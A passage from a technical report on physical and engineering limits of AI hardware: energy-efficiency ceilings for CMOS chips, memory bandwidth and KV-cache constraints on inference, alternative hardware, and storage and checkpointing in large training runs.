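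The wire inputs are harder to estimate. Ho and colleagues assume that capacitance could fall tenfold at best, since better insulating materials would yield no more than a factor of four. They assume that each transistor needs a length of wire about five times the spacing between transistors. That spacing is 48 nanometres (nm) today and 38 nm in the industry's projection for 2037, and their optimistic case shrinks it to 2.5 nm. Voltage matters most because switching energy depends on its square. In theory a transistor can switch at 0.036 volts, but at that voltage circuits make too many errors and run so slowly that leakage wastes more energy than the lower voltage saves. They cite one study in which the best trade-off is near 0.2 volts, and an argument from another that practical chips need at least 0.5 volts.

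The paper's printed range for the wires, 1.5 × 10^13 to 1.3 × 10^18 FLOP per joule, matches its inputs only if the voltage is not squared. Squaring the voltage, as the correct formula does, gives 2.4 × 10^13 to 1.3 × 10^19. The combined estimate seems to use the correct formula, so the error probably doesn't affect it.

Leakage is the current that flows through transistors when switched off. At 10 nanoamperes each, a figure from older designs, the H100's transistors would waste 520 watts. Modern transistors, which wrap the control electrode around a raised fin of silicon, leak so much less that the same calculation gives about 0.01 watts. Ho and colleagues therefore leave leakage out, but warn that it could matter again at very low voltages.

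They then repeatedly draw random values from all the ranges. The typical result is 4.7 × 10^15 FP4 operations per joule, with a standard deviation of 0.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of five in either direction. A chip that efficient would match Carlsmith's estimate of 10^15 FLOP/s for the brain on about 0.2 watts, if it could be supplied with data with that little energy.

### How long the remaining headroom would last

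Rubin performs 1.5 to 1.9 × 10^13 FP4 operations per joule, and the ceiling is 240 to 310 times higher. Ho and colleagues calculated a smaller gap for the H100, a factor of 207, even though Rubin is the better chip. Rubin's gap is larger because they assumed that energy per operation falls with the square of the number of bits. Going from 16 bits to 4 should therefore cut energy by a factor of 16, but Rubin's rated speed rises by less than a factor of nine with that change. Measured at FP16, the gap has shrunk to a factor of 130 to 170.

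If efficiency improves by 40% a year, chips would reach the FP4 ceiling in 16 or 17 years, around 2043. If the ceiling is one standard deviation lower or higher, that becomes about 12 or 22 years. At 5 to 12% a year, the rate of improvement for FP16 since 2022, it would take more than 40 years.

The ceiling also assumes much smaller transistors and lower voltages than the industry plans. The roadmap for 2037 has 0.6 volts, a spacing of 38 nm and no change in capacitance. With those values and a mid-range estimate of 300 wires per operation, the wires alone would limit efficiency to 2.4 × 10^14 FLOP per joule, 13 to 16 times Rubin's level. If efficiency grew 40% a year, it would reach that limit in about eight years. That limit seems a better guide to what conventional engineering will deliver than the full factor of 240 or more, which would require new inventions.

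### Heat and stacked chips

Stacking circuits on top of each other would shorten the wires, but heat makes this difficult. An H100 gives off 700 watts from 814 square millimetres of silicon, and a stack of ten would give off ten times as much through the same area.

The layers also heat one another. Suppose coolant touches only the top of a stack of *n* identical layers. The top layer has to conduct the heat of all *n*, the second layer the heat of *n* − 1, and so on down. If one layer's heat causes a temperature difference of *d* degrees as it crosses one layer, the bottom of the stack is hotter than the top by

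d × n(n + 1)/2

which is 55*d* for ten layers. Hashrate Index's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin NVL72 Specs Breakdown* says that water enters the Rubin rack at 45°C, and Ho and colleagues treat 100°C as the top of the normal range for chips. That leaves 55 degrees. With *d* at just one degree, ten layers would use up the whole margin before counting the temperature difference needed to push the heat into the water.

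Designers could run each layer more slowly, but ten layers at a tenth of the power each do little more work than one at full power. Pumping liquid between the layers would help more, though the channels take up space that the wires between layers need. Hennessy lists cooling as a challenge for true three-dimensional chips, along with fitting enough connections between layers and making the stacks reliably. Memory is easier to stack because it gives off less heat. High-bandwidth memory is the first big success of stacking. By Hennessy's figures, it has 15 times the bandwidth per channel of ordinary memory modules and uses a quarter of the power per access.

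### Other kinds of hardware

Several technologies fall outside the CMOS ceiling because they compute or communicate in another way. Each attacks a different part of the energy bill.

*Analogue in-memory computing* avoids the energy used to move weights by computing where they are stored, much as a synapse does. A grid of memory cells stores each weight as an electrical conductance. When the chip applies voltages to the rows, the current through each cell is the product of voltage and weight, and the currents add up along the columns. In 2023, IBM researchers reported up to 1.24 × 10^13 operations per joule on a chip with 35 million such cells. That is between Rubin's FP8 and FP4 ratings, although IBM used a manufacturing process several generations older. But a large language model has thousands of times as many weights, and analogue cells are noisy and drift over time.

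*Neuromorphic* chips also keep memory beside the computing circuits, and they save further energy by computing only when a simulated neuron sends a signal. Intel claimed in 2024 that Hala Point, a system of 1,152 such chips, does over 1.5 × 10^13 8-bit operations per joule. This is about twice Rubin's dense FP8 rating, but the comparison favors Intel because its test network had most of its connections removed.

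Optical links can reduce the energy needed to send bits off the chip. Light loses little energy with distance, so most of the energy goes into converting signals at each end. NVIDIA's newest Ethernet switch puts the converters next to the switch chip, and Hashrate Index repeats the claim that this makes it five times as power-efficient as the previous generation. If links used a tenth of a site's power, making them five times as efficient would cut the site's total by only 8%.

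Optical computing also uses light for the multiplication, which avoids charging wires inside the calculation. Converting between light and electricity uses much of the energy this saves. Lightmatter reported in 2025 that its processor did 65.5 trillion 16-bit operations per second on about 80 watts, or 8 × 10^11 operations per joule. The H100 is rated at 70% more operations per joule.

Superconducting logic reduces the energy lost in both switching and wires, since a superconductor has no electrical resistance. In 2021 a team at Yokohama National University described a small processor whose devices use 1.4 × 10^-21 joules per switch at 4.2 kelvin. Cooling to that temperature takes roughly a thousand joules for each joule of heat removed, which brings the total to about 1.4 × 10^-18 joules per switch. That is still about 70 times less than the best logic gates in Ho and colleagues' table use,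 and it is the best measured result of the alternatives. But superconducting logic is also the furthest of them from running a large model. The 2021 processor handled only 4-bit data and had about 20,000 switching devices, and nobody has built dense superconducting memory to go with such logic.

### Are the gains nearly over?

Tim Dettmers, a researcher at the Allen Institute for AI who developed widely used low-precision methods, argued in *Why AGI Will Not Happen* (December 2025) that GPUs will no longer improve meaningfully. In his view, their performance per dollar peaked around 2018, and all gains since then have come from features that designers can add only once, such as 16-bit arithmetic, Tensor Cores, high-bandwidth memory, and then 8-bit and 4-bit formats. Smaller transistors improve arithmetic much more than memory, so extra arithmetic units sit idle for lack of data. He expects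 rack-level improvements to run out in 2026 or 2027.

Dan Fu, who leads the Together AI team that writes *kernels*, the low-level programs that run on GPUs, replied the same month. As Together AI's *Research POV* (2025) summarises his case, leading training runs often achieve only about 20% utilisation and inference often less than 10%, so better software could get several times more out of existing chips. Training in FP4 would add to that gain. He also points out that the models people use to judge progress were trained on older hardware and don't yet reflect the effect of clusters of over 100,000 newer GPUs.

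Dettmers's claim about 2018 looks wrong as stated. Epoch AI finds that leading AI chips have become 30% more cost-effective each year, and that raw operations per second grew by about 20% a year even without Tensor Cores and lower precision. Rubin's 3.5-fold gain over Blackwell in FP4 also counts against the claim, because it came without a new number format. If a Blackwell GPU draws about 1.2 kilowatts, FP4 efficiency rose by a factor of 1.8 to 2.3 in one generation, close to Epoch AI's trend.

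The evidence supports his explanation better than the date he gave. FP16 efficiency hardly changed between Blackwell and Rubin, and may have fallen. The FP4 gain seems to have come largely from reassigning silicon, another improvement that designers can make only once. NVIDIA also quietly cut the memory bandwidth in Rubin's specifications but left the arithmetic rates unchanged, which fits his point that it is easier to add arithmetic units than to supply them with data.

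Fu's headroom is limited. Going from 20% utilisation to 100% would give a fivefold gain, which is less than five years of progress at 40% a year. Inference may have more to gain. Golden and colleagues measured NVIDIA GPUs drawing 45 to 60% of their rated power while generating text. A chip that draws half its rated power at 5% utilisation does only a tenth as many useful operations per joule as it is rated for. Software can recover part of that loss, but some of the idle time comes from waiting for memory.

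Dettmers also concludes that a superintelligence could not speed up chip progress because so little is left to find. The CMOS estimate is evidence against this, since it suggests that conventional transistors might allow chips more than 100 times as efficient as Rubin. The superconducting result suggests that other devices could go further. Achieving these gains would take new materials, new factories and years of testing, which intelligence alone can't supply. These requirements limit how fast chips can improve, but they don't show that chips have reached their physical limits.

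## When does memory, not arithmetic, set the limit?

Memory limits a chip's speed when a task does too few operations on each number it fetches. Engineers predict when this will happen with the *roofline model*, which the computer scientists Samuel Williams, Andrew Waterman and David Patterson published in 2009:

attainable FLOP/s = the lesser of peak FLOP/s and (bandwidth × arithmetic intensity)

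*Arithmetic intensity* is the number of operations a task does per byte it reads from memory. Attainable speed rises with intensity until it levels off at the chip's peak. This happens at an intensity called the chip's *balance*, which is its peak FLOP/s divided by its memory bandwidth. Memory bandwidth limits the speed of tasks below the balance, and arithmetic limits those above it.

NVIDIA's reference rack does 2.52 × 10^18 dense FP4 operations per second and reads 1.4 × 10^15 bytes per second from memory, so its balance is 1,800 operations per byte. Using the sparse rating and the bandwidth NVIDIA listed before September 2026 would give about 2,300. At FP16, the chips compute much more slowly, so the balance is only about 210. The model overestimates speed because it treats reading and computing as perfectly overlapping and leaves out delays on the links between chips.

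### One user at a time

A language model answers in two steps (Lockwood, 2026, *What are KV caches really?*). *Prefill* runs the user's text through the model and causes the lag before the answer starts. *Decode* then generates the answer one token at a time.

Prefill handles many tokens together, so the chip can use each weight many times after fetching it. With 4-bit weights and a 10,000-token prompt, the chip does about 40,000 operations per byte of weights. This is far above the balance, so arithmetic limits prefill.

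In decode, by contrast, each new token depends on the one before, so the model has to run and read its weights again for every token. It does about two operations per weight, and a 4-bit weight is half a byte, so it does about four operations per byte, which is one 450th of the rack's balance.

With 4-bit weights, Llama 3 70B takes up 35 GB. A Rubin GPU needs 1.8 milliseconds to read the weights but only 4 microseconds to do the arithmetic for one token. That limits a single user to about 550 tokens per second and leaves the arithmetic units idle more than 99% of the time. *AI Hardware Memory Systems SRAM vs DRAM Inference Architecture*, a personal essay, estimates that decode performs 1.6 operations per byte read, which is consistent with weights of 8 to 16 bits.

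### Getting more from each read

The usual remedy is *batching*, in which the GPU reads each weight once and uses it for all the users, so a hundred users give a hundred times as much arithmetic per byte read. Llama 3 70B would need about 450 users to reach the balance of a Rubin GPU, where arithmetic and memory reads take equal time. Beyond that, adding users slows everyone down without raising total output.

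Lower precision reduces the number of bytes read from memory, so going from 16-bit to 4-bit weights makes a lone user's answer up to four times as fast. It doesn't make the arithmetic units busier, because their peak rate rises more than the number of operations per byte does.

*Speculative decoding* puts the idle arithmetic to use. A small, fast model guesses the next few tokens, and the large model checks all the guesses in one pass, reading its weights only once. It keeps the guesses up to the first wrong one and supplies the next token itself. If it accepts each guess with probability *a*, and the small model makes *k* guesses, the average number of tokens per pass is

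(1 − a^(k+1)) ÷ (1 − a)

If each of four guesses has an 80% chance of acceptance, the large model produces an average of 3.4 tokens per pass. It does five tokens' worth of arithmetic in that pass, which adds almost no time when the arithmetic units would otherwise be idle but reduces total output when a large batch already keeps them busy. NVIDIA (2026) uses a form of this method for the Qwen model, which itself predicts several tokens ahead.

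The table applies the roofline formula to these methods. It ignores the KV cache and the small model's own running time.

| Llama 3 70B on one Rubin GPU | Operations per byte | Tokens/s per user | Tokens/s for all users | Share of peak arithmetic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit weights, 1 user | 1 | 137 | 137 | 0.5% |
| 4-bit weights, 1 user | 4 | 549 | 549 | 0.2% |
| 4-bit, 1 user, speculative decoding | 20 | 1,840 | 1,840 | 1% |
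| 4-bit, 100 users | 400 | 549 | 54,900 | 22% |
| 4-bit, 450 users | 1,800 | 549 | 247,000 | 99% |
| 4-bit, 1,000 users | 4,000 | 250 | 250,000 | 100% |

A *mixture-of-experts* model uses only some of its weights for each token. Most layers of Kimi K2.5 have 384 blocks of weights, called experts. Each token uses eight of them, plus one shared by all tokens. The model has a trillion weights but uses only about 32 billion per token. At 4 bits per weight, generating a token for a single user means reading about 16 GB from memory instead of 500 GB.

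The saving makes batching less effective, because different users' tokens need different experts. If 48 users' tokens pick experts at random, each expert gets one token on average, and the batch uses about 64% of the experts. Batching therefore cuts the weights read per user by just over half, compared with 98% in a model that uses all its weights for every token. Giving each expert 450 tokens at once would take about 22,000 simultaneous users.

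### The KV cache

Increasing the batch size helps less than the table suggests, because each user also needs a separate KV cache. When a model writes a token, it compares that token with all the earlier ones. For each earlier token, the cache stores a *key* and a *value* at every layer. The model uses the key to judge how relevant the token is, and the value holds the information to pass on. Storing them avoids recomputing them, but users with different texts can't share them.

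For Llama 3 70B, the size follows from the design:

bytes per token = 2 × layers × key-value heads × numbers per head × bytes per number

2 × 80 × 8 × 128 × 2 = 327,680 bytes

The first 2 counts keys and values, and a *head* is one of the parallel units that do the comparing. Later versions of the model accept 131,072 tokens of text. The cache for a text that long takes 43 GB, more than the 4-bit weights. A Rubin GPU has room for the weights and the caches of five users with texts of that length. To generate one token for each of them, it has to read about 250 GB, which takes 13 milliseconds. Each user therefore gets at most 77 tokens per second, and all five together get fewer than 400. A single user with a short text could get 549.

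More memory helps here even if it is no faster. PCQuest's *AMD challenges Nvidia with new Instinct MI400 GPUs* describes two AMD accelerators that have the same arithmetic speed and bandwidth (23.3 TB/s) but hold 288 GB and 432 GB. The larger one has room for nine of these users instead of five. AMD also claims up to 30% more throughput than Rubin on another model, but it compared its own laboratory result with one NVIDIA had published earlier. The test also did not measure how quickly each user gets an answer.

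Newer models have much smaller caches. Kimi K2.5 compresses the keys and values in each of its 61 layers into 576 numbers per token. At two bytes per number, the cache takes about 70 kilobytes per token, a fifth of Llama's figure. The longest text the model accepts, 262,144 tokens, takes 18 GB. The reference rack could hold the model and the caches of about 1,100 users with texts that long, a twentieth of the 22,000 users needed to keep the arithmetic units busy on the experts. Generating one token for each of these users would mean reading all of the rack's memory, which takes 15 milliseconds, so each would get at most 68 tokens per second.

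The compression also makes arithmetic more likely to limit the chip. All 64 of Kimi's heads work from the same compressed numbers, so the model does about 120 operations on each byte of its cache, compared with 8 for Llama. At the full length, it does 2.2 trillion of these operations per token, about 35 times as many as the weights require. The usual rule of 2 FLOP per weight therefore badly underestimates the computation needed for a very long text. If Rubin does this work in 16-bit arithmetic, its arithmetic units are busy more than half the time. Storing the cache in 8 bits while keeping the arithmetic at 16 bits would double the operations per byte and make arithmetic the limit. Whether memory limits inference speed, as the essay claims, therefore depends on the model as well as the chip.

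AI agents work with long texts because they keep adding to their own history. In 230 recorded coding and office tasks, NVIDIA found that the median text grew from about 30,000 tokens at an agent's first response to about 200,000 by its 300th. For Kimi K2.5, this increases the cache from 2 GB to 14 GB per agent. SemiAnalysis points out that nearly all of an agent's input at each turn is old text, so a system that still has the cache can skip most of the prefill. The cache must be stored between turns, and operators increasingly move it to cheaper memory or disks. Epoch AI expects a shortage of computing to affect such long-context work most.

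### How a speed target changes the result

An increase in memory bandwidth can produce a proportionally much larger increase in the number of users a system can serve. Suppose a service promises each user 50 tokens per second, which leaves 20 milliseconds for each token. If a machine needs 18 milliseconds to read the weights, it has 2 left for reading users' caches. A machine with twice the bandwidth reads the weights in 9 milliseconds, which leaves 11 for the caches. It also reads the caches twice as fast, so it can serve 11 times as many users.

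This may help to explain some surprising benchmark results. Running the newer Kimi K3 at about 50 tokens per second for each user, 32 Rubin GPUs handled 1,024 requests at once, while 48 of the older GB300 GPUs handled only 48 requests, according to NVIDIA. Each Rubin GPU produced 28 times as many tokens as each GB300, although it has the same amount of memory and only 2.4 times the bandwidth. Per kilowatt, the measure NVIDIA uses, the gain is about 11-fold. The Rubin result is provisional, and the two systems may have run software of different quality.

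A similar comparison between older chips comes from AA-AgentPerf, a test that counts how many coding agents a system can serve at a required speed. NVIDIA reports that GB300 served up to 20 times as many agents per megawatt as the H200, a chip from the previous generation. The requests averaged about 27,000 tokens. The 20-fold ratio is a maximum, and it would probably have been smaller with a looser speed target.

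### Is memory still falling behind?

Engineers have worried for decades about a *memory wall*, in which arithmetic speed improves faster than the memory that supplies the data. Epoch AI's older study *Trends in machine learning hardware* found that the arithmetic speed of AI chips doubled every 2.3 years, memory bandwidth every 4.1 years and memory capacity about every 4 years. At those rates, the number of operations that a chip, to stay busy, must do for each byte it reads from memory rises almost fourfold in a decade.

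Memory bandwidth has grown faster in recent chips. It rose almost sixfold between the H100 in 2022 and Rubin in 2026, from 3.35 to 19.2 TB/s, doubling every 1.6 years. FP16 arithmetic rose only fourfold in that time, but FP8 arithmetic rose almost ninefold, so memory fell further behind at that precision.

Moving from 8-bit weights on an H100 to 4-bit weights on Rubin raises arithmetic throughput 18-fold. Memory bandwidth, measured in weights per second, the more useful unit here, rises 11-fold. To use its full arithmetic capacity, the chip must now do about 910 operations on each weight it reads, up from 590. By this measure, memory has still fallen further behind arithmetic, but much more slowly than in the older study.

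Some of the gain in bandwidth will be hard to repeat. The H100 has five stacks of high-bandwidth memory, while Rubin has eight, each with twice as many data wires. Together these changes account for a factor of 3.2, and faster signals on each wire account for another factor of 1.8. The stacks must sit right beside the processor, which limits how many can fit.

The total memory bandwidth of all AI chips has grown faster still, because companies also bought many more chips. Epoch AI estimates that the chips shipped since 2022 have a combined bandwidth of 70 million TB/s, around 300,000 times the data rate of the global internet, and that this total grows 4.1-fold a year. By Epoch AI's estimate of chip production, arithmetic capacity grew about 3.3-fold a year over roughly the same period. If both figures are right, bandwidth per unit of arithmetic capacity across all AI chips rose by about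 a quarter each year.

The bandwidth total comes from multiplying the number of chips of each type shipped each quarter by that type's bandwidth. NVIDIA's H100 and H200 were the hardest to estimate, because the company reports their sales together and the H200 has much faster memory. Epoch AI modelled the shift from one to the other with a curve fitted to six public clues, such as reports of when the H200 entered mass production. Different assumptions about chip variants gave totals of 68 to 75 million TB/s and growth of 4.0- to 4.5-fold a year. The total includes chips that buyers had not yet installed and leaves out smaller makers such as Groq and Cerebras. The comparison with arithmetic is less certain than the total, because the H100 doesn't support 4-bit arithmetic and a count in H100-equivalents may understate the 4-bit capacity of newer chips.

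### A measure for agent workloads

Buyers can't judge how many AI agents a chip can run from FLOP/s or bandwidth alone. Li (2026) introduced Epoch AI's Inference Performance Index to measure this in *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance*. According to a Russian news report, *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026), the index estimates how many requests a chip can serve at once when each has 262,000 tokens already in the cache and about 1,000 new ones to process. The result depends on arithmetic speed, memory capacity, bandwidth, links and support for low precision.

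Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* applies the index to all the AI chips sold so far. It estimates that the world's capacity for agents grew 4.6-fold between the second quarters of 2025 and 2026, while its capacity for 8-bit arithmetic grew 2.6-fold. The estimate for agents has a 90% range of 4.2 to 5.1 because of uncertainty about shipments and types of chip.

NVIDIA's Blackwell generation accounts for much of the difference. By mid-2026, it made up 50% of the world's peak arithmetic but about 73% of the world's capacity for agents. On the index, one GB300 equals eight H200s.

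Memory alone doesn't explain that factor of eight, since a GB300 has only twice the H200's memory and 1.7 times its bandwidth. Two other changes probably matter as much. Blackwell supports 4-bit arithmetic, which a count of 8-bit operations leaves out. Its racks also closely connect 72 GPUs, while H200 servers connected eight, so each expert in a mixture-of-experts model can process requests from many more users at once.

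Over this year, capacity for agents grew much faster than arithmetic, so the strong memory-wall claim, that memory always holds AI back more with each generation, is wrong. But this is one year with an unusually large design change, and *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* reports that Epoch AI expects slower growth from here. Chips sold in the second quarter of 2026 added only 3.3 times as much agent capacity as those sold a year earlier, and the step from GB300 to Rubin multiplies capacity by about 2.2, not eight. That is close to the 2.4-fold increase in bandwidth.

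The index also measures what the hardware could do with ideal software. In a check with Kimi K3, GB300 achieved about half the predicted throughput. Growth in the index could overstate growth in real capacity if software for new chips takes time to mature.

### Keeping the weights on the chip

Groq and Cerebras addressed the problem by keeping the weights in on-chip memory instead of high-bandwidth memory. Groq's first chip holds 230 MB and reads it at 80 TB/s. The Cerebras wafer holds 44 GB and reads it at 21,000 TB/s, over a thousand times a Rubin GPU's bandwidth.

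Either chip can read its entire memory in two or three microseconds, while Rubin needs 15 milliseconds. But on-chip memory takes up more space per bit, because it typically uses six transistors where HBM uses one transistor and a tiny capacitor. A wafer the size of a dinner plate therefore holds less than a sixth as much data as one Rubin GPU.

Kimi K2.5's weights fit on two Rubin GPUs but would fill 12 Cerebras wafers or about 1,000 of the newer Groq 3 chips, leaving almost no room for users' caches. One full-length cache would take up another 18 GB, over 40% of a wafer. *InferBench*, an unsigned benchmark proposal, sensibly concludes that Groq has the lowest delay for small models that fit in its memory, while GPUs are more flexible.

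Measured speeds support the case for on-chip memory, but less strongly than the bandwidth figures do. In May 2025 the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis tested services running Llama 4 Maverick, a mixture-of-experts model that uses 17 billion of its 400 billion weights per token. Cerebras delivered 2,522 tokens per second to one user, NVIDIA's Blackwell 1,038, and Groq 549. Cerebras was 2.4 times as fast as Blackwell, although each Cerebras chip has thousands of times the memory bandwidth of a Blackwell chip.

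At 2,522 tokens per second, each token took about 400 microseconds. Even at 16 bits per weight, the model would fit on 19 wafers, and reading all of it, one wafer after another, would take only about 40 microseconds. Cerebras had largely removed the memory limit, so more memory bandwidth would hardly have helped. Most of the time probably went on passing results between cores and wafers and waiting for each layer to finish before the next could start.

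Groq reported in November 2024 that a software technique, speculative decoding, raised the speed of Llama 3.1 70B on its existing chips from about 250 to 1,660 tokens per second. On-chip memory would help an AI system whose danger lay in thinking fast, but each copy would need a much larger machine. A system that relied on many copies with long memories would do better on GPUs with HBM.

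## Does storage limit what an AI system can learn or remember?

A running model needs its weights and KV cache in fast memory, but everything else can be stored on flash drives and disks, which are slower but cost far less per byte. AI developers almost never run out of space on these drives, but the drives sometimes read or write data too slowly.

### How much there is to store

The finished model is the smallest item to store. Kimi K3, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, has 2.8 trillion weights. Willison (2026), in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*, gives their size as 1.56 TB, or just under 4.5 bits per weight. They would fit on a pocket drive, and a thief could copy a model this size in about three and a half hours over a one-gigabit-per-second connection.

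Text for training takes more room, but still not much. DeepSeek trained its V4-Pro model on more than 32 trillion tokens. At four bytes per token, that is about 130 TB, roughly the capacity of the largest flash drives on sale. The American company Reflection trained its first open model, described in *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), on 23.8 trillion tokens, of which only 13.7 trillion were distinct. The distinct tokens take up 55 TB, about as much as Zheng and Meister's generous estimate for the synapses of one brain. The 245 billion web pages Reflection started from would take up far more, about 25 petabytes (PB) if a page averages 100 kilobytes.

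Video takes more storage than text. An hour of compressed high-definition video at 5 megabits per second takes 2.25 GB, so a million hours take over 2 PB. A fleet of 10,000 cars, each recording from eight cameras at that rate for two hours a day, would produce about 130 PB a year.

A training run also saves its state at intervals so that it can resume after a breakdown. Each saved state, or *checkpoint*, is several times the size of the finished model. A checkpoint for Beam took up 7.7 TB, about 15 bytes for each of the model's 501 billion weights. Twelve of those bytes store the weight at 32-bit precision and two running averages used to calculate its next adjustment.

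| Item | Approximate size | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro's weights | 0.8 TB | 1.6 trillion, mostly at 4 bits |
| Kimi K3's weights | 1.56 TB | Download size |
| One Beam checkpoint | 7.7 TB | Reflection's figure |
| Beam's training text | 55 TB | 13.7 trillion distinct tokens |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro's training text | 130 TB | 32 trillion tokens |
| A million hours of video | 2.25 PB | 5 megabits per second |
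| All of Beam's first-stage checkpoints | 15 PB | One every 250 steps, if kept |
| A year of recordings from 10,000 cars | 130 PB | Eight cameras, two hours a day |

### Why large runs save so often

In most large training runs, all the GPUs work in step, so one failure stops the whole job. The job then restarts from the last checkpoint and repeats all the work done since.

The more parts a machine has, the sooner one of them fails. *MCCL* (2026) repeats an estimate that if each network link lasts five years on average, the first link in a cluster of 100,000 GPUs would fail in under half an hour. This is consistent with dividing five years by 100,000, which gives 26 minutes. *SPARe* (2026) cites measurements showing that, for jobs on more than 32 GPUs, the time between failures is inversely proportional to the number of GPUs.

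Reflection's record of training failures is among the most recent and detailed. The first stage of Beam's training ran on 6,144 GPUs for 21.9 days, though Reflection used the cluster for other purposes for 1.7 of those days. In the remaining time, the job recovered from 103 interruptions, one every 4.7 hours. The causes included power faults, broken network cards, memory errors and expired login credentials. The job typically took 9.7 minutes to restart and another 50 to get back to 95% of its normal speed. In 19 cases it crashed again before reaching that speed. Steps that counted towards the final model took up 77% of the run's time. This share rose to 92% in the last fifth of the steps, after Reflection fixed a batch of faults.

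At Beam's failure rate, a cluster of 100,000 GPUs would be interrupted every 17 minutes. Salpekar, Varma and colleagues (2026), in *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs*, estimate 18 minutes from Meta's production data. The close match is partly luck. Meta's job on 32,000 GPUs had 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers a day. At that rate, with eight GPUs per server, a cluster of 100,000 GPUs would be interrupted only every 50 minutes. Failure rates evidently depend on the site and the hardware as well as on the number of chips.

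Saving often wastes time on saving, and saving rarely wastes more work at each failure. *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) expresses the trade-off as

share of time lost = δ/T + T/(2M)

where δ is how long training pauses for each save, T is the interval between saves and M is the average time between failures. The loss is smallest when T = √(2δM). The formula leaves out the time needed to restart.

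| Pause per save | Time between failures | Best interval | Time lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 seconds | 4.7 hours | 17 minutes | 6% |
| 30 seconds | 18 minutes | 4 minutes | 24% |
| 1 second | 18 minutes | 46 seconds | 4% |

The pause must therefore be short on a very large cluster. Reflection nearly eliminated it by having Beam's GPUs copy their state into the servers' ordinary memory while computing the next step. A separate program then wrote that copy to storage. Training had to wait only if the copying hadn't finished when it was time to change the weights.

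The storage still has to finish writing one checkpoint before the next is due. Beam's steps took about three seconds each, so saving every 250 steps meant writing 7.7 TB in about 13 minutes, or 10 GB/s. Each GPU in the cluster had a 50 GB/s network connection, five times what the whole job needed for checkpoints.

Checkpointing a larger model on a larger cluster requires faster storage. At 15 bytes per weight, a checkpoint of Kimi K3 would take about 43 TB, and writing one every 46 seconds would require over 900 GB/s. Few shared storage systems are that fast, but the newest checkpoint can be stored elsewhere. *FlashNext-RL* (2026) describes a run that wrote 923 GB to the training server's own flash drives in 70 seconds, at the risk of losing the checkpoint if someone replaced the server. Other systems keep the newest checkpoint in the memory of neighbouring machines. *Leto* (2026) reports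 a test of this method on 64 GPUs in which recovery took 88 seconds, including 53 seconds to repeat lost steps.

Saving a model can take much longer on cheaper equipment. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to training, reports network storage that accepted only about 50 megabytes per second, so a 152 GB model took 50 minutes to save. At that speed, one of Beam's checkpoints would have taken 43 hours. Even in larger clusters, according to *FFTrainer* (2025), the network to the drives often has less bandwidth than the one between the GPUs and can become the bottleneck during a save.

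At well-equipped sites, storage accounts for little of the time lost to failures. If Beam lost half a checkpoint interval of work at each of its 103 interruptions, repeating that work took about 11 hours, or 2% of the run. Reflection timed one restart during a later stage of training and found that loading the checkpoint took 12% of the recovery time. Salpekar and colleagues found that failures at 100,000 GPUs stopped training for 10 minutes out of every 18. Reconnecting the GPUs took over three of those minutes, while the time for loading and other start-up work hardly grew with scale. They cut the stall to three minutes by letting the healthy parts of the cluster continue while the failed part copied its state directly from other GPUs. Drives caused 4.4% of the interruptions in Meta's smaller job, compared with 23% for HBM.

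### When reading data slows training

Janapa Reddi models the supply of training data as a ratio:

ρ = (data the chips consume per second) ÷ (data the storage delivers per second)

Consumption is the number of examples per step, times the size of each example, times the number of steps per second. If ρ exceeds 1, the chips wait for data. He puts the demand for text at under 1 megabyte per second on a single machine. Beam's figures agree. It consumed about 50 million tokens every three seconds. At four bytes per token, that is 65 megabytes per second for all 6,144 GPUs, which one ordinary flash drive could supply.

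Training on pictures can require reading data from storage much faster. Janapa Reddi gives the example of ResNet-50, an older and fairly small network that classifies photographs. Training it on eight GPUs requires reading about 2 GB/s, which he says can saturate a single drive, although the fastest drives now read at several times that rate.

The difference comes from how much arithmetic a model does on each byte it reads from storage. Beam did about 35 billion operations per byte of text. ResNet-50 does roughly 25 billion operations per photograph, or about 230,000 per byte, since each photograph is about 110 kilobytes. A model that does much more arithmetic on each picture is therefore much less likely than ResNet-50 to be slowed by its drives.

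The processors that unpack the photographs can also be the bottleneck. By Janapa Reddi's figures, one worker process prepares about 850 photographs a second, so 64 prepare 54,400, which he considers fewer than the eight GPUs could use. However, his figure of 2 GB/s equals only about 18,000 photographs a second, so unpacking would slow this machine only if its GPUs ran three times as fast as that.

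Video would be a heavier load on a cluster like Beam's. If a model of Beam's size turned each second of video into 300 tokens, the cluster would process 54,000 seconds of video every second and read 34 GB/s, about 500 times as much as for text. A rack of fast drives could supply that, but the cluster would also have to decode the equivalent of nine live video streams per GPU.

### Working memory on flash drives

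AI agents create a newer demand for storage because operators move an agent's KV cache out of HBM while the agent waits for a program or a person. The cache can go to the server's ordinary memory or flash drives, but Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia launches BlueField-4 STX storage architecture for agentic AI at GTC 2026* explains that the data must then pass through the server's main processor, which adds delay and can leave the GPU idle.

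NVIDIA's new storage system, CMX, avoids that detour. A dedicated processor, BlueField-4, controls the flash drives and handles encryption and error checking. All the GPUs in a group of racks can reach the drives over the network, so an agent can pause on one GPU and resume on another.

According to Blockchain News' *nvidia bluefield 4 ai storage platform*, each BlueField-4 has a connection of 800 gigabits per second, or 100 GB/s. A Rubin GPU reads its own HBM 192 times as fast. Reading Kimi K2.5's full-length cache of 18 GB takes the GPU about a millisecond from HBM and 0.18 seconds over one BlueField-4 connection.

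The model needs the cache for every token it writes, so if it worked directly from flash it would produce only five or six tokens a second. The system therefore copies the cache back into HBM first, which takes a fraction of a second, and the agent then writes at its usual speed. Without a stored cache, the GPU would have to process the whole text again. At 40% of a Rubin GPU's FP8 peak, running 262,144 tokens through Kimi K2.5's weights takes about 2.4 seconds, and comparing the tokens with one another takes even longer. Restoring the cache from flash is more than ten times as fast as reprocessing the text. NVIDIA (2026) claims that the system raises output and power efficiency by up to five times, but that is a vendor's maximum, and the gain will be small for agents that rarely pause or have short histories.

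Here too, speed limits storage before capacity does. A petabyte of flash could hold the caches of about 70,000 agents at 14 GB each. But one BlueField-4 connection can restore only about seven caches per second, so it could serve about 430 agents if each resumed once a minute.

### Storing a record and learning from it

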